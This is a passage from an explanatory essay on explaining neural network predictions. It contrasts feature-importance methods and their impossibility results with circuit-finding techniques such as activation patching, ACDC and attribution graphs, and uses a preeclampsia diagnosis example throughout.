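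This does not help a user who is unaware of the difference. In a follow-up survey, Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more often. That would spare users some confusion, but it would give them little more reason to trust the result, because two methods can agree on a wrong ranking.

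### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proved that one can't in general infer from a positive score that increasing the feature would raise the output, or from a score near zero that the feature doesn't matter. People often make both inferences. The paper cites a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to show that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of patient survival.

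The theorem covers any method with two properties. The scores must sum to the output, and if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score must depend only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the feature can take a continuous range of values, that the baseline includes cases some distance from the patient, and that the model could be any of a large class of functions made of straight pieces. Ordinary neural networks satisfy this last condition.

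Now imagine a user who sees only the scores and wants to know how the model would respond if one feature changed by a limited amount. She might ask whether a higher reading would raise the predicted risk. Let sensitivity be the probability that she says yes when the answer is yes, and specificity the probability that she says no when the answer is no. Someone who flips a coin has 0.5 for each, and someone who always says yes has 1 and 0. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, whatever rule she uses to interpret the scores,

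specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where both numbers are for the least favourable models in the class. She therefore has no guarantee of doing better than the coin.

An example with one feature shows why. Suppose two models both predict a risk of 10% at the baseline blood pressure and 45% at the patient's. In the first model, the risk climbs steadily and is still rising at the patient's reading. In the second, it peaks at 60% just below the patient's reading and is falling when it reaches 45%. Because the scores must sum to the change in predicted risk, blood pressure gets +35 points in both models. But a slightly higher reading would raise the risk in the first model and lower it in the second. The proof shows more generally that for any behaviour near the patient and any score, there is a model that has both, because the function can bend as needed between the patient and the baseline.

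Bilodeau and colleagues give two pieces of evidence that this failure also occurs outside the worst case. First, they take a very simple family of curves, *ax*ⁿ − *x* with *a* drawn at random from a normal distribution, and show that under mild conditions the sign of the score is wrong between a quarter and half of the time. Second, they trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets (five of tables and three of images), changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the scores predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but on images no method did much better than chance.

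The image result is perhaps the least damaging, because the experiment concerned single pixels and people don't read heatmaps pixel by pixel. The results for tables are more worrying, because SHAP is often used on tables of patient measurements.

### Asking a narrower question

The theorem leaves several things possible. If a model is linear, the usual methods describe it correctly. A plain gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. The theorem also assumes that the user has only the scores, so it doesn't cover a user who knows more about the model.

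Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then measuring that. A doctor who wonders whether a different blood pressure would change the prediction can enter different values and run the model again. To calculate how many runs this takes, they assume that the output never changes faster than the feature does, and ask whether a 5% change in the feature can move the output by more than 1%. If it can, each run with a random value has at least a 40% chance of showing it, so five runs will show it with a probability of at least 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, they estimate roughly 20,000 runs.

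Another option is to score groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that single-feature scores can fail even on extremely simple functions if some features are correlated. In one way this is a stronger negative result than Bilodeau's, which needs more complicated functions. *Sum-of-Parts* also proves a positive result for scores assigned to whole groups. Group scores seem natural in medicine, where signs and symptoms often come in clusters that doctors already recognise.

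### Newer methods for language models

AttnLRP (2024), a newer method than LIME and SHAP, scores input tokens by passing a quantity called relevance backwards from the model's output through its layers, using rules designed for transformers. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared AttnLRP with six other existing methods and one of their own, VTRACE, on models that answer questions about images. They used the deletion and insertion curves of Petsiuk and colleagues to measure how likely the model's original response was as they removed or restored tokens.

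When Yuan and colleagues removed only image patches on one benchmark, AttnLRP had a deletion area of 0.384, compared with 0.439 for attention rollout, an older method that combines attention weights across layers. Lower is better for deletion. AttnLRP also scored better on insertion, where higher is better, with 0.563 compared with 0.539. VTRACE had the best scores on both, at 0.352 and 0.600. These curves are easiest to interpret when all the methods explain the same fixed responses from the same unmodified model, as they did here. However, Yuan and colleagues designed VTRACE, and their comparison includes neither SHAP nor integrated gradients. A better deletion score also does not solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

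The same experiments also showed that methods that rank words and image patches together tend to rank the words too high. In one example, a model correctly counted two dogs in a photograph, but two recent methods put no image patches among their ten most important tokens, listing option letters, punctuation and words from the question instead. VTRACE corrects for this by hiding the image, the text and then both, and using the two-player Shapley formula to divide the total credit between image and text. After the correction, seven of the top ten tokens were image patches.

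In a 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues consider importance methods helpful for triage, debugging and a first audit, but not enough on their own to explain a model's internal computation. This seems about right for the methods in common use, but VTRACE goes somewhat further by tracing each input's influence through the words the model writes while reasoning. In a question about a photograph of an officer, the patch showing his cap ranked 164th out of 176 when Yuan and colleagues counted only its direct influence on the answer. It rose to 51st when they followed the single strongest path through the written reasoning, and to 2nd when they added up all the paths, including those through words such as "wearing" and "badge". VTRACE still gives the user a ranking of words and image patches, without the paths that produced it.

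## How is a circuit account of a model's answer built?

Researchers build circuit accounts by changing the activity inside a model and measuring the effect on its answer. The simplest experiments are the older ones with whole attention heads. Newer methods use internal features and are based in good part on those experiments.

### Copying activity between runs

The basic experiment is activation patching, in which a researcher copies some of a model's activity from one run into another. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, explains it with a pair of sentences. "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" should continue with "Mary". If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the right continuation is "John". The experiment then goes as follows:

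1. Run the model on the original sentence and save all its activations.
2. Run it on the altered sentence, but overwrite one activation with the saved one. This might be the residual stream at one token and one layer.
3. Let the later layers run as usual, and measure the model's preference for "Mary", meaning its score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".
4. Repeat for every other token and layer.

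Suppose the preference is +3 on the original sentence and −3 on the altered one. If patching one activation raises the altered run's preference to +1.5, the patch recovers 4.5 of the 6 points between the two runs, or three quarters.

Nanda did this with GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In the early layers, only patches at the second "John" had much effect, because no other word differs. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved directly to the last token, where the model makes its prediction. Something in those layers must therefore carry information about the giver to the end of the sentence.

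Patching picks up only what differs between the two sentences. Both call for a name, so this pair can't reveal how the model recognises that a name should come next. The result also shows where the information is, but not what the model does with it. Here the original activity goes into the altered run, which tests whether it is enough to restore the right answer. A researcher can instead copy altered activity into the original run, which tests whether the answer gets worse without the original activity. Nanda considers restoring the right answer much stronger evidence.

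Activation patching has several other names, including causal tracing and interchange intervention (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Zhang and Nanda found little consensus on how to apply it (2024, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*).

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used experiments of this kind to find a circuit for these sentences in GPT-2 small. The task is to name the person who receives something, which in grammar is the indirect object. Over 100,000 sentences the model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, by an average of 3.56 points. (Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives the same model an accuracy of only 79.7%, probably because it counts an answer as wrong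 whenever any other word comes out ahead.)

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. A head can affect the output directly or by changing what later heads do, and ordinary patching mixes the two effects. Wang and colleagues separated them with a variant called path patching. They replaced a head's output with the output it produces for a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along the direct route from that head to a chosen target. Their first target was the model's output, and they worked backwards from there.

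Three heads near the end of the model did most to favour "Mary". On average they put 59% of their attention on the right name, and further tests showed that they copy whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues called them name movers. Using path patching, they traced the name movers' preference for "Mary" over "John" to four heads in layers 7 and 8, the layers where Nanda saw the information move. These four heads attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from both mentions of him. They depend on earlier heads that detect a repeated name. Together, the heads find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that is left.

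The whole circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Most of them matter at only one place in the sentence, so the circuit includes 1.1% of all combinations of head and token position. When Wang and colleagues replaced the activity of all the other heads with averages, the preference for the right name fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of it. This measure differs slightly from Mueller and colleagues' faithfulness fraction, which subtracts the preference that remains when the whole model is ablated.

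Even a score as high as 87% does not show that the circuit includes everything the model uses. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the preference fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally contribute little took over. They suspect this comes from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so favors networks with backup components. The OR model of blood pressure and urine protein poses the same difficulty.

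They therefore added eight of these backup heads to the circuit and tried a harder test. If the circuit is complete, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should affect both equally. This was roughly true when they removed random sets of heads or a whole group. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets whose removal left the circuit and the model 3.09 points apart, which is 87% of the original preference. The circuit also doesn't explain what the MLP layers do, although GPT-2 small can't do the task when all the MLP layers after the first are knocked out.

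Perhaps the most persuasive evidence for the circuit is a successful prediction about when the model makes mistakes. If the model picks the right name by discarding the repeated one, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the milk, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7% without the extra sentence. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

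### Automating the search

Finding this circuit took a lot of manual work. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) divided the usual procedure into three steps. Researchers choose a task and a way to measure performance on it, decide which parts of the model to treat as units, and then patch repeatedly to remove every connection the task does not need. Their program, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), automates the third step.

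ACDC treats attention heads and MLP layers as nodes and the connections between them as edges. It starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each node it takes the incoming edges one at a time and replaces the activity on that edge with activity from an altered prompt. It then checks how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the full model, using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. If *G* is the full model and *H* is what remains of it so far, ACDC deletes an edge for good when

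*D*(*G*, *H* without the edge) − *D*(*G*, *H*) < τ

where *D* is the KL divergence and τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

One test used sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and people had already found all 68 by hand. Sawant and Krejčí conclude that ACDC rediscovered complete circuits without human help, but Conmy and colleagues report that the method is sensitive to the choice of altered prompts and fails at some settings. For two tiny models with known algorithms, ACDC did badly when it replaced activity with activity from altered prompts, but recovered the circuit perfectly when it used zeros. A person still has to choose the task, the measure and the threshold, and then work out what each remaining head does.

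ACDC is slow as well, since it has to run the model again for each edge it tests. Nanda's attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. If an edge carries the activity *e* on the original prompt and *e*′ on the altered one, and *L* is the measure of performance, then

effect of patching the edge ≈ (*e*′ − *e*) · ∂*L*/∂*e*

The estimated effect of patching an edge is the change in its activity multiplied by the slope of the output with respect to that activity. Estimating every edge at once takes one run on each prompt and one backward pass to compute the slopes. Nanda calculates that, for a larger version of GPT-2 and a prompt of 100 tokens, estimating the effect of every head at every position this way is about 30,000 times faster than patching them one by one.

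Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, turned this into a way to find circuits, called edge attribution patching. They scored every edge and kept those with the largest estimated effects. On two of three tasks, the results were closer than ACDC's to the circuits that people had found, even though the scores were poor estimates, accounting for only 27% of the variation in the real effects of patching on the one task where the researchers checked. They suggest using the fast method to discard most edges and ACDC to examine the rest. They also acknowledge that circuits found by people are an imperfect standard. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two kinds of failure in which attribution patching misses components that matter. If researchers use the method as a first filter, these misses are worse than false alarms,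 because researchers can check a false alarm later but may never return to a discarded component.

One cause of error is the same as for the patient with a fever, since an edge whose effect has levelled off appears not to matter. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, fixed this by borrowing from integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), blends the two prompts in *m* steps, from the altered one to the original, and averages the slopes:

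score = (*e*′ − *e*) · (1/*m*) Σ (slope at each step)

Five steps were enough for EAP-IG. Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks with GPT-2 small, measuring faithfulness with the same fraction as Mueller and colleagues. Circuits from EAP-IG were at least as faithful as those from plain edge attribution patching. The gap was largest on tasks such as completing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". There the plain method needed 1,000 edges to find a circuit that worked at all, partly because it kept attention heads but discarded all the connections leading into them. But on the indirect-object task, when performance was measured as the difference between the two names' scores, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from real activation patching soon passed 0.8.

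Hanna and colleagues point out that edge attribution patching uses essentially the same formula as an older method for scoring input tokens. So a fast circuit method can fail for the same reasons as an importance score. The circuit method has the advantage that researchers can then ablate the rest of the model to see whether the circuit still works, as Hanna and colleagues did.

These circuits would still be of limited use to a doctor. An attention head may have many unrelated functions, so a list of heads is little help in working out what the model inferred about her patient. The methods also need pairs of prompts that differ in one controlled respect, and ordinary clinical notes don't come in such pairs.

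### Building a readable copy of the model

Attribution graphs address both problems by using internal features as the units and tracing one answer to one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic makes them. The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder approximates a single MLP layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and every later one.

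Let *x*ₖ be the residual stream at layer *k*, and *y*ₖ the real output of the MLP there. The transcoder computes the strengths of its features at that layer, *a*ₖ, and an imitation of the MLP's output, *ŷ*ₖ:

*a*ₖ = JumpReLU(*E*ₖ*x*ₖ)

*ŷ*ₖ = *D*₁,ₖ*a*₁ + *D*₂,ₖ*a*₂ + … + *D*ₖ,ₖ*a*ₖ

The weights *E* determine what each feature responds to, and the weights *D* determine what it writes to each layer. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero, which keeps most features inactive.

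Training minimises the sum of two losses. One penalises inaccurate imitation, and the other penalises the use of many features:

reconstruction loss = Σₖ ‖*ŷ*ₖ − *y*ₖ‖²

sparsity loss = λ Σᵢ tanh(*c* · ‖*d*ᵢ‖ · *a*ᵢ)

The second sum runs over every feature *i* in every layer. Here *a*ᵢ is the feature's strength and ‖*d*ᵢ‖ is the overall size of the weights it writes with. The function tanh is 0 at 0 and levels off at 1, so an inactive feature adds nothing and a very strong one adds at most λ. The sum therefore roughly counts the active features. Researchers choose λ and *c*. If λ is too small, hundreds or thousands of features may be active at once, which is too many to read. If it is too large, the imitation becomes poor. In the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an average of 235 of the 30 million features were active on each token.

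Letting features write to several layers makes the graphs shorter. Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer test model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With ordinary transcoders, the graph contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this chain into features at the first layer. This collapse makes the graph easier to read, but it may also be a case of the mechanistic unfaithfulness that Olah describes.

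In the replacement model, the transcoder's imitations replace all the MLP layers, while the attention layers stay the same. Small errors in one layer affect the next, and even in the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore make a corrected version for each prompt, called the local replacement model. At every layer and token, they add back the difference between the real MLP output and the imitation. If the real output was 10 and the transcoder gave 8, they add 2. The activations and final output then match those of the original model exactly.

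The correction guarantees this match however bad the transcoder is, so the match is not evidence that the transcoder has found the right mechanism. The correction is also fixed. If a researcher suppresses an internal feature, a correction of 2 stays 2, even though the activity behind it might have changed in the real model. Error nodes represent these corrections in the finished graph. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a reader cannot trace an answer back past an error node.

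Ameisen and colleagues also freeze attention: they record how much each token attended to every other token and treat those amounts as fixed. This greatly simplifies the calculation, but the graph then shows what information moved between tokens without showing why it moved. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku was given three options for the year the Second World War ended and correctly answered B. The graph traced "B" to a feature that was active on the correct option, but it did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. The indirect-object task would probably have the same problem, because a graph with frozen attention would leave out the central step in Wang's circuit, in which some heads change where the name movers attend.

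### From the copy to a graph

An attribution graph has nodes for the tokens of the prompt, the active internal features, the errors and the most likely outputs. Each edge has a weight, which for an edge from one feature to another is

*A* = *a* × *w*

Here *a* is how strongly the source feature is active on this prompt. The virtual weight *w* is the combined strength of all direct routes from the source to the target through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Routes that pass through another internal feature appear as separate edges.

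Suppose a feature for high blood pressure has a strength of 2 and a virtual weight of 0.6 to a preeclampsia feature. The edge is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. If a pregnancy feature adds 1.5, an error node adds 0.3 and some other feature subtracts 0.4, the total input to the preeclampsia feature is 1.2 + 1.5 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 2.6. If this is above the feature's threshold, the feature is active with a strength of 2.6. (These numbers are invented.)

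Some importance methods also multiply a strength by a slope, and they can be inaccurate where the slope changes. The local replacement model, however, freezes attention and replaces the MLP layers, so the total input to each feature is a weighted sum, and the edges into that feature add up to it exactly.

A complete graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges and rescale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. If *M* is the table of rescaled edges, the influence of every node on every other node, by paths of any length, is

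*M* + *M*² + *M*³ + …

*M* covers direct edges, *M*² covers two-step paths, and so on. If pregnancy provided half of a feature's input and that feature provided 40% of the input to the answer, the path between them would have an influence of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The researchers keep the nodes and edges with the most influence on the answer. They ignore signs, so the nodes they keep include those that push strongly against the answer.

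Pruning loses some of the explanation. In a graph of how a model completed an acronym, light pruning left 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87, while the default setting left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70. Many pruned graphs have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

Researchers therefore simplify further by hand, labelling each feature and then combining features that play a similar role. For the made-up organisation "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "Digital" in different ways. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so the researchers merged the three into one group. No automatic method they tried could produce all the groups they needed. The simple diagrams in their papers therefore depend on human judgement about which features belong together and which parts of the graph are worth showing.

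The last step is to test the diagram on the original model. If the diagram shows one group activating another, suppressing the first should weaken the second and change the answer accordingly. Lindsey and colleagues fix their labels and groups before they make these measurements, which reduces the temptation to adjust the explanation to fit the results. They rely most on changes in the model's answer, because the way they apply the suppression guarantees some of the effects inside the model. However, Ameisen and colleagues say they usually try the suppression over different ranges of layers and use the range with the largest effect. A successful test therefore shows that a group can have the predicted effect, but it may exaggerate how large the effect normally is.

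### The preeclampsia case

Lindsey and colleagues applied this method to the question about the pregnant patient with high blood pressure. In their full prompt, she is 32, has nausea and has a blood pressure of 162/98. Claude 3.5 Haiku's two most likely answers were "visual disturbances" and "proteinuria" (protein in the urine), both signs of preeclampsia.

Features related to preeclampsia were active before the model had written anything. Some respond most strongly to the word itself, some to descriptions of the condition's symptoms, and others to any discussion of the condition. The researchers merged these features into one preeclampsia group.

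In the simplified graph, groups for pregnancy, abdominal pain, headache, high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests feed into groups for possible diagnoses, with preeclampsia the leading one. Pregnancy is the strongest input to the preeclampsia group, followed by high blood pressure, and the other findings contribute much less. The model also activates features for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, such as cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) and cholestasis (reduced bile flow). These are reasonable alternatives because they can also cause pain in the upper right abdomen and abnormal liver tests. The preeclampsia group then activates features for further signs that would support the diagnosis, including vision problems and protein in the urine, and these features lead to the answer.

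A feature-importance method would give each finding a score. The scores below are invented for illustration, since Lindsey and colleagues did not run such a method. The last column describes their graph.

| Finding in the prompt | Importance score (invented) | Role in the attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| 30 weeks pregnant | 0.36 | Strongest input to preeclampsia |
| Blood pressure 162/98 | 0.27 | Second strongest input to preeclampsia |
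| Pain in the upper right abdomen | 0.14 | Weaker input |
| Raised liver enzymes | 0.11 | Weaker input |
| Headache | 0.08 | Weaker input |
| Nausea | 0.04 | Not among the groups they describe |

To test whether the preeclampsia group drives the answer, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited it in the original model. The features for further signs of preeclampsia also switched off, and the model's answer changed to asking about decreased appetite. That symptom fits the gallbladder and bile duct disorders that had been active as competing diagnoses.

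Lindsey and colleagues call their diagram a partial account because many other medical features were also active, including some with little apparent connection to the diagnosis. In similar cases, the model seemed to use many rules of thumb at once, some less clinically sound than others. They also warn against concluding that interpretability tools are good enough to justify trusting a model's medical answers without a human expert.

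## Why might an account of interacting parts explain more than a list?

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, they changed a step between the doctor's question and the model's answer. A list of importance scores for the patient's findings has no entry for that step, so nobody could have used such a list to predict what happened. The case for circuits as a kind of explanation starts from this difference. It has four premises:

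1. Importance scores describe how a model's output depends on its input.
2. Two models can depend on their input in exactly the same way and still reach their outputs by different steps.
3. Some questions about a model have different answers depending on those steps.
4. A circuit account describes the steps.

If all four are true, a correct circuit account can answer questions that importance scores can't. The argument doesn't establish how good existing circuit accounts are, and an incorrect one will give wrong answers to the same questions.

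### Two models with the same outputs

Suppose two tiny models decide what to ask a patient about next. Each has two inputs, *p* for pregnancy and *b* for high blood pressure, which are 1 if the finding is present and 0 if absent. Each has two outputs, one for asking about vision and one for asking about protein in the urine.

The diagnosis model first computes an intermediate value *d*, which stands for preeclampsia, and uses it for both outputs:

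*d* = max(0, *p* + *b* − 1)

vision = *d*, protein = *d*

The direct model has no intermediate value. It computes each output straight from the findings:

vision = max(0, *p* + *b* − 1)

protein = max(0, *p* + *b* − 1)

Both models output both questions if the patient is pregnant and has high blood pressure, and otherwise output neither. Their outputs also match for every value of *p* and *b* between 0 and 1 and outside that range, so no test that only changes the inputs could distinguish the models.

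Importance scores can't distinguish the two models either. For the vision output, integrated gradients starts from a patient with neither finding and raises both inputs together from 0 to 1. The output stays at 0 until halfway, then rises with a slope of 1 for each input. The average slope for each input is 0.5, so each finding scores 0.5 in both models. SHAP gives the same scores. Scoring pairs of features doesn't help, because the interaction value between the two findings is +1 in both models.

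Holding *d* at 0 for a patient with both findings stops the diagnosis model from producing either question. The direct model has no *d*, so the nearest equivalent is to hold its vision neuron at 0, which leaves the protein question in place.

| | Diagnosis model | Direct model |
|---|---|---|
| Vision and protein outputs, both findings present | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients for pregnancy and blood pressure | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
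| Interaction value | +1 | +1 |
| Vision and protein outputs after holding one neuron at 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 |

This matters to anyone who has to repair the model. Suppose a hospital finds that the model points to preeclampsia too readily in women who had high blood pressure before pregnancy. In the diagnosis model, an engineer can correct *d* and both questions will change. In the direct model, she could correct the vision question, see the error disappear from her tests of that question, and leave the same error in the other.

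The example also shows why finding a concept inside a model isn't enough. The direct model's vision neuron is active for exactly the same patients as *d* in the diagnosis model, so a researcher who only looked for activity that tracks preeclampsia would find it in both models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt a stricter standard from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. For a pattern of activity to represent preeclampsia, it must carry information about preeclampsia, the model must use that information, and the pattern must be capable of being wrong. A researcher checks the last requirement by inserting the pattern for a patient without preeclampsia and seeing whether the model treats her as having it. Inserting *d* makes the diagnosis model ask both questions. Turning on the direct model's vision neuron produces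 only one question, which is poor evidence that the model is treating her as having preeclampsia.

### Implementation invariance

Integrated gradients must give both models the same scores because it uses only the slopes of the function that maps inputs to outputs, and these are the same however a network computes the function. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* adopts as an axiom that networks with identical outputs get identical scores, and calls this implementation invariance.

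The paper's defence of the axiom is reasonable. Feature scores divide credit for the output among the inputs, without regard to what happens in between. Training can also produce different weights for the same function, depending, for example, on the random numbers it started from. A user would not want pregnancy to score 0.5 in one model and 0.3 in another that always gives the same answers. On this view, the scores in the table are correct, but they were never meant to show what the engineer wanted to know.

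Some scores for pairs of features also satisfy the axiom. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) extends integrated gradients to pairs in a way that preserves the invariance. It criticises an earlier method that detects interactions by examining a network's first layer, because two networks can compute the same function with very different first layers.

However, some importance methods break the axiom, so the first premise is not true of all of them. *Axiomatic Attribution* names DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, an older relative of AttnLRP. Both work backwards through the network, replacing slopes with differences over larger steps, and these differences do not in general combine across layers as slopes do. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) adds guided backpropagation. These methods could in principle give the diagnosis model and the direct model different scores. But the user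 would see only two different lists of numbers for pregnancy and blood pressure, and could not tell from them which model had the intermediate step. Guided backpropagation is a reason for caution, because it can give different scores to equivalent networks, yet its maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the network they were supposed to explain.

### What philosophers mean by a mechanism

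Philosophers of science had worked on this kind of explanation long before researchers applied it to neural networks. The influential paper *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) describes a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to an end condition. Its examples include mechanisms in neurobiology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, philosophers in this tradition mostly avoid strict definitions and try to capture how scientists use the idea.

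Ayonrinde and Jaburi illustrate the difference with a metal rod that expands when heated. We can explain this by the law that metals expand when heated, which is enough to predict what the next rod will do. A mechanistic explanation adds that heat makes the atoms vibrate more, which pushes them further apart on average and so lengthens the rod. This explanation gives a chain from cause to effect without gaps, and someone could intervene at each link. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, consider this support for intervention a key virtue of mechanistic explanations.

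In a circuit, the entities are internal features or attention heads, and their activities are the ways they excite or suppress one another. The organisation is the pattern of connections, which provides much of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues point out that the techniques for scoring inputs also work on internal parts, so a researcher could rank a model's internal features by importance. But the resulting list might put preeclampsia first and pregnancy second without showing that one activates the other. To satisfy the fourth premise, an account has to include the connections between the internal parts as well as the parts themselves.

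Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's, and only behaviourally faithful if just the outputs match. Olah's mechanistic faithfulness is a close idea, but he compares the effects of changes made inside the explanation and the model, while they compare the activations at each layer.

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) have the more ambitious aim of understanding how a trained system works as a whole. They argue that society needs this understanding for purposes such as safety, and that research on explaining AI has failed to provide it because it has followed a divide-and-conquer strategy. They want researchers to borrow the discovery strategies of the life sciences. Their criticism also applies to much of the circuit work they might be expected to welcome. An attribution graph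 explains one answer to one prompt, so a doctor with a correct graph for one patient could still know little about how the model would handle the next.

### When only the inputs matter

A doctor may only want to know what the model would predict if her patient's blood pressure were lower. For that question, the diagnosis model and the direct model are interchangeable. She can run the model again with the lower reading, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, and a circuit would add nothing.

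Medicine has a broader version of this objection. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, discuss the philosopher Alex John London, who argued in 2019 that doctors often succeed without a robust causal model by relying on associations that studies have confirmed. He therefore thinks accuracy should come before explanation, and that demanding explanations could delay the use of beneficial systems. Mattioli and Pelillo disagree with him about medicine in general but concede that a feature-importance method may be enough to communicate a patient's risk. They think a doctor who has to justify an intervention needs a mechanism or a counterfactual, meaning an account of what would have changed the result.

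Counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change for the model to give a different output, weaken the case for circuits somewhat. For example, one system for detecting pneumonia produces a version of a patient's chest X-ray changed just enough to give a different diagnosis. This tells the doctor something an ordinary heatmap doesn't, without describing any step inside the model.

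A circuit shows what caused the model's answer, but a doctor justifies a treatment by what causes the disease and what the treatment would do to it. If an X-ray classifier relies on a hospital's label in the corner of the image, a correct circuit will run from the label to the diagnosis. The doctor would then have good reason to distrust the classifier, but would learn nothing about the patient's lungs from the circuit.

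The better reply to the objection concerns untested inputs. Thirty yes-or-no findings can occur in more than a billion combinations, and free-text notes have no such limit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that any explanation based on behaviour alone must either leave out large parts of this space or describe it coarsely, and so is a poor guide to cases unlike those already tested. Two real models that agree on every patient in a hospital's records might still differ on the next one. Suppose the next patient's notes say that a specialist has ruled out preeclampsia. If a model works through a diagnosis step, the sentence should suppress that step and remove both follow-up questions. If it has learned a separate association for each question, it might drop one and keep the other. Someone who knows the mechanism has a reason to test such notes before a patient is affected. Wang and colleagues similarly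 used their circuit to find sentences that would make GPT-2 small name the wrong person, though they admitted that a person could have found these sentences without it.

Williams and colleagues stress that the doctor who wants to re-run the model and the researcher who wants its mechanism have compatible aims. They think circuit researchers have made too little use of behaviour, and recommend carefully designed studies of edge cases and patterns of failure, because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways. Researchers would use input tests to identify plausible mechanisms, then intervene inside the model to decide between them.

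### The right level of detail

A mechanism explains a network's output only if it is described at a useful level. A record of every multiplication and addition in the network is a complete mechanistic explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that it even amounts to a formal proof that the input leads to the output, but is seldom a good explanation. At the other extreme, a diagram in which "symptoms" leads to "medical knowledge", which leads to "answer", would be short and probably true, but it would fit both the diagnosis model and the direct model.

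Williams and colleagues reply that other sciences cope with the same problem. A neuron's firing is a single step in one account of the brain and a mechanism of opening and closing ion channels in another. Neither account is the real one, and which is more useful depends on what the researcher wants to do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise hold that someone who wants to monitor or steer a model may be content with a rougher explanation than someone who has to guarantee its safety. For the engineer repairing the preeclampsia error, the right level is the one that includes *d*. She can check this because an account at that level predicts what happens when she changes *d*, while the coarser diagram does not.

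The two papers differ on whether there is one true account. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a trained network contains a unique ideal explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers try to approximate. Williams and colleagues doubt that networks have a single natural division into parts. They note that sparse autoencoders yield finer or coarser features depending on the settings researchers choose, and suggest that this looks like a failure only to someone who expects a single right division. If they are right, two different circuits for the same model output could both be correct, which makes it harder to tell when a circuit is wrong.

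There may also be no level at which a person can follow the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi raise the possibility of "alien concepts", which matter to a model's calculations but which no human could understand. They conjecture, without offering an argument, that such concepts are few or unimportant, and say their field could not succeed unless some version of this conjecture is true. In medicine, the risk is perhaps greatest where a model does better than doctors, since it may then be using patterns they have no name for.

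### Models that are readable from the start

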